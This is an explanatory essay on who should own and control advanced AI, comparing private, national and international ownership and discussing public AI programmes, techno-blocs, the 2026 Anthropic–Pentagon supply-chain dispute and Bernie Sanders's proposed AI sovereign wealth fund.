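# Public, Private and National Control of Advanced AI, and the Case for International Ownership

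## What "public" and "private" mean for an AI system

Public ownership of artificial intelligence (AI) is the idea that a government, or another body acting for the public, should own the most capable AI systems instead of private companies. Supporters disagree about which public should own them. Some mean the citizens of one country, who would hold shares in AI companies through a state fund or run a national system through their government. Others mean everyone in the world, and favour *international ownership*, in which the legal title belongs to a body governed jointly by many states or by the world's people. Whether international ownership is necessary depends a good deal on what makes a system public, and people use the word "public" in at least five senses.

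### Weights, compute and who can refuse whom

A *model* is the part of an AI system that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers train a model by running a program that works through an enormous body of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called *weights*, to improve its outputs. When training ends, the weights are a file, which a thief or a customer could copy like any other file.

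Running that file takes *compute*, which means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) says that training a modern model takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months. The model also needs chips for every answer it gives. The paper calls weights without compute "inert".

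Most people use a frontier model without having a copy of it. Their question goes to a data centre that the maker owns or rents, where chips use the model's weights to compute an answer and send it back. Programmers do the same through an API, which lets one company's software send requests to another's. The maker can refuse a request, raise the price, cut off a user or retire the model.

TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of vendors' announcements, gives examples of each. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of Claude Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, only to organisations that pass its verification programmes and to business customers through its security product. It has committed not to retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027. Google scheduled the price of Gemini 4 Carbon to double at the end of November. Even a top-ranked model can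 be unavailable. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks models, put Claude Fable 5 first on its index and noted that the model was unavailable at the time.

With an *open-weight model*, the maker publishes the file, and anyone may download it and run it on their own machines. The maker cannot see what users ask or switch off their copies. It usually keeps the training data and methods private, and it alone decides whether the next version will be open too. Tan and colleagues add that the licence can be weaker than it looks. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, contains restrictions and allows Meta to revoke it. After revocation, a hospital or school would still have the file but would no longer have the legal right to use it. Their remark about inert weights applies mainly to the largest models, since small ones, as they grant, run on ordinary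 computers.

Companies control the most advanced AI models at the end of 2026. The eight models on TecAdmin's list for November come from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, and nobody outside those companies can download any of them. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on the ranking site Arena, shows Anthropic with six of the top ten places overall in the last full week of the month, Google with three and Meta with one. Arena ranks models by blind votes, so it measures user preference more than capability, and OpenAI is missing from that top ten although Artificial Analysis (2026) placed its GPT-6.2 Astra second in November. The rankings differ on the order, but every maker that IT之家 names is a company.

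Open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag as the number of days an open model took to reach a score that a closed one had reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. Three months is not long, but keeping the gap that small depends on companies continuing to give their models away, and they can stop.

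### Five senses of "public"

*Ownership* is legal title to a system or company, including the right to sell it and take its profits. *Control* is the power to decide what to build, who may use it and when to shut it down. One party can easily own a company that another controls. For example, a founder with few shares but most of the votes controls a company that other people own, and a government can forbid an export without holding any shares.

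*Access* concerns who may use a system and on what terms. There are degrees of access, from typing into a website to downloading the weights and altering them. *Benefit* concerns who gains from the system, including people who never use it, such as a patient who takes a medicine it helped to find. *Accountability* concerns whom the controllers must answer to. They answer to a group if that group can demand an explanation and can penalise or replace them if the explanation is inadequate.

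Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025) make a similar division in *Public AI*, a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. They ask whether an infrastructure has public attributes (it is open and accessible), public functions (it serves goals of public interest) and public control, and they list public funding and public production separately. Neither openness nor a good purpose is enough for them, because a firm can use open software for purely private ends and a closed private system may serve good purposes too. Their minimum condition is public control, which they hold does not require state ownership.

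Their category of control includes both governing a system and overseeing it. Separating control from accountability helps when considering international ownership. An intelligence agency, for example, may completely control a system while almost nobody outside the government can question the agency about it. The table lists five types of system and the typical arrangement for each.

| System | Who owns it | Who controls it | Who has access | Who benefits | To whom the controllers answer |
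|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial chatbot open to all | Shareholders | The company | Almost anyone online, on the company's terms | Users, and shareholders through profits | Shareholders; courts and regulators where the company operates |
| Open-weight model from a private company | The company, which grants a licence | The company for new versions; each user for a downloaded copy | Anyone may download; only those with enough compute can run a large one | Users, firms that build on it, the company's reputation | Shareholders; for a downloaded copy, only the law that binds its user |
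| Classified state system | The state or its contractor | An agency or the armed forces | Cleared staff | The nation, as its government judges | Ministers, and perhaps a committee of the legislature |
| Company in which a state fund holds half the shares | The fund and private shareholders | Whoever has the votes on the board | The company's customers | Citizens through the fund; private shareholders | Both sets of shareholders |
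| Open model that public money pays for | Public institutions | Those institutions for new versions; each user for a downloaded copy | Anyone may download; some hosts offer it free | Users, and speakers of languages that the market neglects | The government and taxpayers of the country that pays |

Who owns an AI system does not determine who may use it. A state can own a system that almost no citizen may use, and hundreds of millions of people can use the product of a company in which the state holds no shares. A half-owned company is harder to classify. If a state fund held 50% of the shares, as one recent bill proposes, the company would be half publicly owned and half of any dividends would go to the treasury, but the shares alone would not settle who appoints the directors or whether the fund may vote against a risky product.

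Publicly funded open models come closest to being public in every column. One example is Switzerland's Apertus, which a non-profit host, the Public AI Inference Utility, runs free of charge on compute from donors in several countries. In the last column, though, even Apertus is public only within Switzerland. A user in Kenya can download and keep the weights but has no vote on what the Swiss institutions train next.

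### How advocates define public AI

"Public AI" is a recent technical term in policy writing. The Public AI Network (2024), an advocacy group, credits it to Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who published an essay in 2023 calling for AI "by the people, for the people." Later writers have built on the definition in the network's white paper, *Public AI: Infrastructure for the Common Good*. Under this definition, an AI system is public if it meets three requirements.

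- *Public access.* Everyone can use the system directly, free or at cost, because some capabilities matter so much for taking part in public life that nobody should go without them.
- *Public accountability.* The public takes part from planning to maintenance and has ultimate control over development.
- *Permanent public goods.* Funding lasts, and no private party can later fence off what the public has paid for.

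The permanence requirement addresses the worry that AI firms will do what firms in young markets often do, which is to sell cheaply until customers can no longer leave and then raise prices or let quality slip. The network cites social media, search and app stores as examples. A chatbot that is free this year would therefore meet the access requirement but not the permanence requirement.

The definition depends mostly on accountability. The network asks that the public have ultimate control but doesn't specify which public, and it explains in a footnote that it chose the word "public" partly to hold a coalition together. Its examples are the American highways, the BBC, libraries and power grids, each of which people in one country pay for and supervise through their government. A reader could therefore accept the whole definition and still picture a purely national system.

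Tan and colleagues, several of whom belong to the network, turned the definition into four principles. Public money and infrastructure should support running and improving models as well as first training them. Everyone should be able to build, adapt and use competitive models. Institutions that answer to the public should host and maintain them. Private companies should make, or be required to make, commitments on openness, safety and community control. In 2024 the network wanted the public to have ultimate control, whereas Tan and colleagues ask for institutions "accountable to the public", including universities and non-profits as well as governments, national laboratories and public utilities. Such institutions are easier to build, but the standard is looser, because few citizens could name the board of a non-profit or dismiss it.

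They argue that publishing weights is not enough. They reply "Access is not governance" to the obvious objection that the market already meets the need, with companies offering strong models cheaply or for free. Alibaba withdrew the free version of its programming tool Qwen Code in April 2026, and press reports said Meta was turning to closed models after Llama 4. These cases show that a user's access lasts only as long as the company's policy, but not that a public institution would be steadier, since governments also cancel programmes.

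It is also unclear whether public institutions can keep up. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions, has received more than 10 million hours of chip time on four public supercomputers, but Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of its models so far is "unremarkable" beside the leading open families. By their count, as of January 2026, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B had 6 million monthly downloads from the hosting site Hugging Face, against 900,000 for Pythia from the non-profit EleutherAI and 170,000 for the Allen Institute's OLMo 3-7B. One exception is CLAP, a model for sound and language from the non-profit LAION, which had 14 million. Because LAION had the support of public supercomputers, Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that public backing can help a non-profit match private firms. But CLAP is one specialised model, and downloads measure popularity more than capability,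 so this is weak evidence about frontier models.

Sieker and colleagues grade systems on six levels of publicness instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. The lowest level is open components from a company, such as PyTorch, the programming library that Meta released. The second is Hugging Face's hosting site, which is private but serves many public ends. The next two levels are government computing centres, such as the EU's AI Factories, and data produced as a public good, such as Mozilla's collection of recorded voices. OLMo is on the fifth level, fully open but dependent on commercial computing. The highest level is Alia, a Spanish system with public data, public models and public computers.

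A gradient describes AI projects better than a line between public and private, because almost every public project still buys its chips from a handful of companies. But the gradient's six levels don't account for where the people affected by a system live. Alia gets the highest mark because the Spanish public sector provides every layer, and it would get the same mark if it affected people far outside Spain.

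### Four ways in which governments build it

In *The Global Rise of Public AI*, Sitaraman and Parek (2025), two researchers at Vanderbilt University, adopt the narrower sense of "public" that governments use. They call AI public when a government leads its development, at any layer from chips and cloud computing to models and applications. They exclude open-source work without government backing because governments do not direct it. Their definition therefore excludes an open model built by volunteers, which Sieker and colleagues would place somewhere on their gradient, but includes a system that a ruling family finances and directs. The Public AI Network would probably not consider that system public, because the public has very little control over it.

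From programmes in nine countries and regions, Sitaraman and Parek distinguish four approaches. One country often uses several at once, for different layers.

In *outsourced provision* the government obtains AI from private firms by contract, subsidy or donation. The pilot of the National AI Research Resource in the United States gives researchers computing time and model access that come mostly from companies, including Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Anthropic. India's national programme, IndiaAI, has arranged access to more than 18,000 chips through ten bidding companies. The companies keep the hardware and rent it out at a discount for an initial 36 months. This approach is quick, but it leaves a government dependent on its suppliers and, over time, less able to judge what it is buying. In terms of the five senses, access becomes more public but ownership does not change.

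In *networked collaboration*, the state provides the money and a network of universities, research institutes and non-profits makes the decisions. New York State funds Empire AI this way. Its computing centre is at the university in Buffalo, where hydropower is plentiful, and scientists from the partner universities make the technical decisions. Canada spreads its money over several AI institutes. Such networks train people and support research that no investor would fund. Sitaraman and Parek doubt that the networks can match private firms unless they become much larger and their funding outlasts elections.

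China and the United Arab Emirates are the examples of *state-corporation fusion*, where the state acts through companies it invests in or influences. China's national and local governments supply venture capital to AI start-ups and hold stakes in some of them. In the Emirates, members of the royal families invest in AI projects and also head the agencies that regulate them, so outsiders often cannot tell how involved the government is. Fusion gives the state more say over what gets built than a supply contract would. Sitaraman and Parek admit that it is hard to establish whether this influence serves the public or the investors.

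A *public option*, the last of the four, is a service that a government funds and runs alongside private ones, as a public library coexists with bookshops. Japan's ABCI computing system is open to public researchers and to companies. Examples among models include Falcon, from the Emirates, which is meant for Arabic speakers, and AuroraGPT, an American research assistant. Public options widen access and put some pressure on private prices, but they require steady spending and staff whom governments find hard to hire.

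Sitaraman and Parek also predict that outsourcing and fusion will deepen inequality, because the returns go to private owners, and that networks and public options are less likely to do so. The prediction is plausible but untested, since most of the programmes were too young in 2025 to have any measurable effect on incomes. A fund that paid dividends to every citizen could also reverse the predicted effect of the fusion model.

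All four approaches serve a national purpose, or a regional one in the case of the European Union. Sitaraman and Parek describe governments that steer the sector towards national aims, and they expect rivalry to push more of them to build their technology at home so that no foreign power controls it. That is a reasonable aim for a government, but it divides people who use "public" to mean "belonging to the state" from those who use it to mean "answerable to everyone concerned".

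### The argument for international ownership

The case for international ownership takes the second of these meanings and follows it beyond the nation. In numbered form it runs as follows.

1. The main division in advanced AI lies between public and private control, and not between rival blocs of states.
2. A system is public only if those who control it answer to everyone it affects.
3. When one state holds a system, its controllers answer to that nation, even if the whole world may use the system.
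4. Advanced AI affects people in every country, and the world should treat it as a *global public good*: a good whose benefits reach people everywhere, from which nobody can shut others out and which one person's use does not diminish.
5. Conclusion: a body that many states or the world's people govern jointly should own advanced AI.

Different people accept different parts of this argument. The Public AI Network is close to premise 1 when it locates the danger in a few unaccountable firms. *Public AI*, an essay on the AI policy site of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, is also close to it when it urges governments to stop treating AI as a national competition. Both want the public in control, but neither goes as far as premise 2, because neither requires that this public include everyone a system affects. Sitaraman and Parek could accept premise 3 as a description and still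 call the system public, because they consider government direction sufficient.

The essay on the OECD site ends by calling for AI as a "globally accessible digital public good", which matches most of premise 4. But it recommends open models and cooperation among national programmes, with no common owner.

The conclusion does not yet follow, because premises 2 and 3 are about accountability and the conclusion is about ownership. Sieker and colleagues hold that infrastructure can be public without being publicly owned, as long as the public governs or oversees it. The same could be true between countries. A treaty might give other nations a real say over a system that an American company or the Chinese state still owned. Reaching the conclusion requires a further premise that this say would not last, or would not bind the owner when it mattered most.

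## Whether ownership divides AI more than the rivalry between blocs

Premise 1 is that the main division in AI is between companies and the public, whichever country the companies come from. Chesterman (2026) writes in *Silicon Sovereigns*, an essay for the *American Journal of International Law*, that the most important divide "may not be East-West or North-South but public-private". Governments and journalists often describe AI instead as a race between countries, above all the United States and China.

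Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, thinks AI is moving economic power, and increasingly political power, from governments to companies. He accepts that there are also divides between the United States and China and between rich and poor countries, but he considers this change larger and thinks it affects countries on both sides of each divide. The United States and China are competing over advanced chips. Some 750 million people have no stable electricity, and more than two billion have no internet connection. A UN advisory body examined the most prominent international efforts to govern AI and found that the seven rich countries of the G7 belonged to all of them, while more than a hundred states belonged to none.

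### The evidence that power has moved

Publicly funded universities did the early work on the kind of model behind ChatGPT. In 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models in the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly survey of the field. Money and people explain much of the change. In 2021 the US government put $1.5 billion into non-defence academic AI research, and Google spent as much on one laboratory, DeepMind. Industry's models that year were on average 29 times larger than universities' models. Two decades ago about 20% of new PhDs in AI went into industry, and Chesterman puts the recent figure at around 70%.

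Companies still make the leading models, but these numbers compare them only with universities. Chesterman needs more evidence to show that power has left governments, because a government that trains no models may still be able to give orders to the companies that do. He says that most states outside the EU have been wary of regulating AI for fear of losing a competitive advantage, and that the companies' lawyers outmatch the government's in court. He also cites OpenAI, whose non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Within days Altman was back and new directors had replaced the board. But that was a conflict between financial interests and a non-profit's directors, and no government took part.

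The reluctance to regulate is better evidence, but it also supports the opposing view. If governments leave companies alone because they fear falling behind other countries, then rivalry between states is one source of private power. China's government did not hold back, and it succeeded in imposing its will on companies. Between 2020 and 2023, its purge of technology companies wiped trillions of dollars off their share value and left Alibaba in six parts. Chesterman reports this himself, and adds that Washington or Brussels might balk at the cost.

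He compares today's technology companies to the East India Company, which in the early nineteenth century had its own army and, by his account, controlled half of global trade. He concedes that today's companies may lack that economic or military weight, but argues that their cultural and political influence is arguably greater. The comparison is closest when an army depends on a company's service. In 2022 and 2023, Ukraine's forces relied on Elon Musk's Starlink satellites for internet access, and Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, recounts that nobody could be sure who had the final say over their use.

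### Three claims inside premise 1

Someone who calls ownership the main division may mean that private companies hold most of the power over AI, that ownership predicts behaviour better than nationality does, or that it matters more morally. Any one of these claims could be true without the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

One could test the claim about power by collecting cases in which a company and a government wanted different things, and recording who prevailed and what they lost in doing so. Counts of models and researchers are poor evidence here because they measure who can build a system rather than who can refuse an order.

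Testing whether ownership predicts differences between AI systems better than bloc does would require comparing private and state-owned systems in both the United States and China. If ownership is the better predictor, a private American model should resemble a private Chinese one more than it resembles an American government model, for example in what it refuses to do and who may buy it. This comparison is hardly possible at the frontier, because companies make nearly all the models and there are almost no state-owned ones in either country.

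The available evidence suggests that ownership is the better guide to a company's commercial decisions, and nationality to its models' political content. Alibaba withdrew a free product in 2026 and Meta reportedly turned away from open models, which looks like a Chinese and an American company responding to similar commercial pressure. But the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, censor discussion of the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, the persecution of the Uyghurs and the status of Taiwan. Private American companies face no equivalent of the Chinese rules of 2023, under which a model's output must agree with "core socialist values". *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) connects DeepSeek's censorship with these rules.

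The moral claim needs an argument about what the powerful owe to the people they affect, which no tally could supply. Chesterman provides part of that argument when he says that users have an interest in restraining AI companies but no leverage over them, and that the companies, which do have the leverage, have no interest in restraint that would limit their profits. This counts against private ownership only if a public owner would do better, and a public owner will probably serve the people who can remove it from office better than it serves anyone else.

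### The case for blocs

Defenders of the bloc view can reasonably reply that if companies build nearly all frontier models, ownership varies too little to explain why AI develops differently in different places. Law does vary: Anu Bradford's *Digital Empires*, as Chesterman summarises it, describes three competing models for regulating technology, with the American one based on markets, the European one on rights, and the Chinese one centred on the state.

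One company may have to follow the rules of more than one bloc. The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers AI systems to users in the EU, wherever the company has its offices. Under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, the EU can fine large online platforms up to 6% of their annual turnover. In the United States, by contrast, President Trump repealed his predecessor's order on AI safety soon after he returned to office in 2025.

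In *Digital Disintegration*, Weymouth (2025) tries to explain why blocs form, starting with private power. A few companies control what everyone else needs to build or use AI. Nvidia supplies 92% of the graphics chips in data centres, and Taiwan's TSMC accounts for 65% of the output of the world's contract chip factories. Nvidia also owns CUDA, the programming interface that most AI developers use, so it sets a technical standard for the whole field. Weymouth calls such companies "digital warlords". Trade law does little to restrain them, because governments designed it to discipline other governments.

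On his account, states respond by forming *techno-blocs*, alliances of governments and companies that coordinate control over chips, compute and other inputs and exclude outsiders. A state contributes what it has, such as cheap energy, capital or market access, and gets advanced technology in return.

Of the four cloud services that Weymouth names as dominant, three belong to American companies (Microsoft, Google and Amazon) and the fourth to Alibaba. A country's share of the world's compute does not show whether ownership divides AI more than the rivalry between blocs, because a Microsoft data centre on American soil counts as both American and private. The share does give a rough upper limit on how much computing power a government could direct, though not whether the owners would obey.

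American dealings with the Gulf show how a bloc forms. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China and coordinated its controls with the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make the equipment for chip factories. Later it sorted other countries into tiers and put the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in restrictive ones. In 2025 the Emirates secured access to leading Nvidia chips by agreeing to adopt American security standards and offering finance and cheap energy. The deal includes a large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, operated by American cloud providers and the Emirati firm G42. China builds its own ties by exporting cloud services along with cables, surveillance systems and government software. One study that Weymouth cites found 97 Chinese cloud zones in 37 partner countries.

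These blocs are loose, and Weymouth says a state may join several. The Emirati fund MGX is helping to pay for data centres in France that the country presents as part of a "third way" between American and Chinese dominance. Germany is developing a "sovereign" AI system for its public services with the American company OpenAI, using the cloud of the German firm SAP.

Weymouth's explanation also fits European rules, which aim at powerful companies, better than the export controls of 2022, which aimed at China. Washington would have had that motive however many firms made the chips. But if Weymouth is even partly right, premise 1 and the bloc view are compatible, because private power helps drive governments into blocs. Chesterman's own evidence suggests that fear of losing to another bloc, in turn, makes governments reluctant to restrain private power.

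### When companies and states strengthen each other

Singh and Reuel distinguish four modes, in which a company weakens or strengthens a state, or a state weakens or strengthens a company, and they examine one case of each. They reject the idea that governments lose whatever companies gain, which talk of a public-private divide can suggest.

Their example of a company weakening a state is Meta, whose platforms Russian operatives used to interfere in the 2016 American election. Their example of a state weakening companies is the EU, whose Digital Services Act and AI Act impose audits, disclosure and fines. They cite DeepSeek as a company that strengthens a state, because it censors its models and has supplied technology for hundreds of products and government services in China, including surveillance systems that report to the security services. They cite the United States under Trump as a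 state that strengthens companies, because the government cut regulation and promoted Stargate, a programme by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres by 2029.

The Meta case is the weakest of these. One state used a company's platform against another state, so the episode is as much an example of rivalry between countries as of corporate power, and Singh and Reuel admit that they cannot tell whether such companies mean to undermine anyone. They also have no measure of power, so they cannot determine which mode is the most common or the most important. Their cases do show that the relation changes with time and place. Russia used Meta's platforms to interfere in an American election, but the platforms later carried so much dissent inside Russia that the Kremlin banned them in 2022.

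### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense in 2026 is the best recent test of whether an AI company and a government can refuse each other. Anthropic and three other American companies had signed contracts with the Pentagon in July 2025 worth up to $200 million each, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, relayed Anthropic's statement that Claude was the only frontier model on the department's classified systems. It also noted reports that American forces had used Claude in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and that Anthropic had then asked the Pentagon how Claude was used.

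The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's court filing on its dispute with the Pentagon. According to the filing, the Pentagon insisted in September 2025 on having Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic dropped all its restrictions except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance violates Americans' fundamental rights.

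On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In March the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two separate laws. The designation keeps a supplier's products out of Pentagon systems and stops contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Officials have traditionally applied it to suppliers with links to foreign adversaries, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

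In August a federal judge in California struck down one of the two designations, ruling that it did not meet the terms of the statute and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The rulings are compatible, according to the law firm Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The law behind the first designation requires a bad motive on the supplier's part, and the Washington majority held that the law behind the second does not. The dissenting judge thought that both laws required one.

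The majority's reasoning bears on premise 1 because it concerns control. The judges found that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing things the company wants to prevent. They held that the Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that Anthropic would shape Claude to refuse tasks the department considered both necessary and covered by its contract. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), another law firm's analysis, adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after delivery. The court thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. By this reasoning, almost any supplier of a trained model keeps some control over what it sells.

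Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, written on 20 November, Morse (2026) expected the full court to grant the request.

One can read the dispute as a clash between private and public power. Anthropic told the best-funded military in the world that its product would not do two things, and kept to that for months. Hegseth complained to Congress that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, should not have "sole decision-making over what we do". Amodei replies that he accepts the military's authority over operations and sought limits only on broad areas of use. The punishment cost Anthropic billions of dollars in business, by its own estimate, but did not cripple it. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian newspaper report, the company raised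 $81.3 billion on the Nasdaq on 19 November, more than any earlier stock-market listing. Parts of the government also seem to have still wanted its technology. Reuters' *Federal agencies skirt Trump’s Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026) relays a Politico report, which Reuters could not immediately confirm, that a Commerce Department centre was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos model in April despite the ban.

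On the other reading, a state was disciplining its own champion. By Harris and Cho's count, the Pentagon had agreed by 1 May to use AI from eight companies, including Google and xAI, on classified systems. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that the Pentagon's announcement covered seven companies and "lawful operational use". The government lost one supplier and found several more without buying a share in any of them. It also had other means of pressure, such as the export restrictions it briefly placed on two Claude models in June.

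The second reading explains more of what happened, but it overstates the state's success. The Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic and make its contractors stop too. But it did not get Claude for the two uses Anthropic had ruled out, and one court found that it had broken the law in trying to get it. Neither side could force the other to accept its terms. This supports a modest version of the claim about power, that the leading companies can refuse their own government and survive, at least in a country where they can sue it.

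The claim about prediction is poorly supported. Google, xAI and Anthropic are all private American companies, yet Google and xAI accepted terms that Anthropic rejected. An observer in 2025 could not have used ownership or nationality to predict which company would refuse. A simple version of the bloc view also predicts poorly, since a government that cared only about beating China would be unlikely to have given one of its strongest AI companies a label meant for foreign adversaries.

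### Answerable to which public

Chesterman's comparison with the East India Company is a good test of the remaining moral claim because Britain eventually put the company's power in public hands. After the Indian Rebellion of 1857, the government decided it could no longer leave such power to a private firm. Under the Government of India Act 1858, the Crown took over the company's territories, armies and administration, and a Secretary of State answerable to Parliament replaced its directors. Chesterman thinks governments could conceivably take over the largest AI companies in a similar way, though he saw no appetite for it when he wrote. American proposals for public ownership suggest that some politicians have since come to favour the idea.

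If the division between public and private matters most morally, the Act of 1858 should count as a great improvement. Ministers whom Parliament could question and dismiss replaced the directors chosen by the company's shareholders. But Indians had no vote for that Parliament, so they had as little say over the Secretary of State as they had had over the directors.

The dispute over Claude had a similar limit. The surveillance Anthropic refused to support was of Americans, and its stated objection rested on Americans' rights. The Pentagon answers to an American president and Congress. A Kenyan whose messages an American agency might read had no representative on either side, and would not have gained one if the government had bought Anthropic. So public ownership is morally better than private ownership mainly for members of the public that owns the AI, and premise 1 can support international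 ownership only if "public" already includes people outside the owner's borders.

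## Putting AI companies under national public ownership

American politicians and AI executives have proposed several degrees of public ownership. Nearly all of the proposals stop short of a full takeover like Britain's of the East India Company. Most would give the government some of the companies' shares, but they differ over whether it would also get a say in what the companies do.

### From non-voting shares to full takeover

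The weakest form is owning *non-voting shares*. The government receives part of any dividends and gains if the company's value rises, but cannot vote on directors or policy. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, favours small stakes of this kind in companies that benefit from public compute, defence contracts or access to chips. The US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel works nearly the same way. Its shares carry votes, but under the terms Intel announced in August 2025, the government has no board seat and votes with the board on most matters.

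*Voting shares* let the government help choose the directors, who appoint the chief executive and approve the largest decisions. A *golden share* gives the government only a veto over certain decisions, with no claim on profits. The US government obtained one in U.S. Steel when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought it, and the veto covers decisions including plant closures, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. A golden share in an AI company might let the government block the release of a new model.

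A *public competitor*, which Sitaraman and Parek call a public option, would leave the private companies as they are. In the newspaper column *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim takes the Tennessee Valley Authority as the precedent. In 1921 Henry Ford bid for a government dam and factories on the Tennessee River. Congress turned him down and later created the authority, which expanded public control over the region's power. A public AI developer would have a harder job, because a dam can produce cheap electricity for decades, while a frontier model is out of date within a year or so.

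Under *utility regulation*, the companies stay private, but a commission approves their prices and requires them to serve every customer on the same terms. American states regulate many electricity suppliers this way, usually where one company has a local monopoly. AI, by contrast, has several competing suppliers. A duty to serve everyone would also clash with safety restrictions, such as Anthropic's limits on who may buy Mythos 5.2. The commission would have to write exceptions, and so decide who may use the most capable models.

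In a *full takeover*, the state acquires the whole company. The US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation for property it takes, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone had a combined valuation of about $1.8 trillion in the first half of 2026. The government would get the weights and the data centres but could not make the researchers stay. Sen reports in *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia* that Trump ruled out nationalising the leading AI companies when a reporter asked him about it in October.

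The table shows what each form would secure for the public of the country that adopts it.

| Form | Ownership | Control | Access | Benefit | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | Part | None | No change | Part of the profits | No change |
| Voting shares | Part | Shared, through the board | No change unless the directors want one | Part of the profits | Some directors answer to a public body |
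| Public competitor | All of the new service, none of the private ones | The same | Public terms for the new service | Its users, and others if private prices fall | The government answers for the new service only |
| Utility regulation | None | Prices and terms of service | A right to service | Customers, through lower prices | Companies answer to a regulator and the courts |
| Full takeover | All | All | As the government decides | As the government decides | The government answers to voters and courts |

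The order from weakest to strongest is rough, because a regulator that owns no shares can have more power over a company than a shareholder who owns 10%.

### How the Sanders bill would work

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who sides with the Democrats, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. The bill combines voting shares with a public fund. A *sovereign wealth fund* is a pool of investments that a government owns, often funded by oil revenue.

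The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI. AI here includes data centres, the chips inside them, advanced robotics, and models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, roughly what the most capable models of 2023 needed. Both Nvidia and OpenAI would therefore owe the tax.

A company with other lines of business would first have to separate them from its AI business, within 90 days of the law's enactment. Google, for example, would have to split Gemini and its AI data centres from search and advertising. Afterwards the two companies could not own stock in each other, share directors or run joint ventures. Ninety days is very short. AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, took two years to break itself up after agreeing to in 1982.

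The company would then pay the tax in new shares, enough to give the Treasury half of every class of stock. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder holds 20 with ten votes each, and outside investors hold 80 with one vote each, so the founder has 71% of the votes. The company would issue the Treasury 20 ten-vote shares and 80 one-vote shares. The Treasury would then have half the votes, the founder's portion would fall to 36%, and every existing owner's claim on the profits would halve. American Action Forum, a conservative policy institute, points out that this would override company bylaws and the board and shareholder votes normally required to issue new shares.

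Sanders calls the tax "one-time", but whenever the company later issued shares, even to its own staff, it would have to issue an equal number to the Treasury, which would keep the public's stake from falling below half.

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. Its seven members would serve five-year terms: a chair, a vice-chair, a representative of labour, a manager of public investments, an expert on AI, an expert on privacy, and a representative of public safety or national security. The president would nominate each member from a list, with four lists written by the Senate majority leader and three by the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm the nominees. No more than four members could belong to the same party. Members could not own shares in the companies or have worked for one in the previous two years, and could not join one for five years after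 leaving the commission.

A party that held both chambers would write all seven lists, although *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes the names on them as bipartisan. The party's leaders would have to consult senior members of the other party on five of the lists but could ignore their advice. The president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Members of the Federal Trade Commission had the same protection in 2025, and Trump dismissed two of them anyway.

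The commission would vote the fund's shares and elect as many directors as those votes allowed. These directors would pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this reduced profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026) reported that Sanders wanted "equal representation" on each board when he announced the plan. The final text may give the fund more than that, because a holder of half the votes could often choose the whole board. In contested elections at most American companies, the candidates with the most votes win, and some shareholders never vote.

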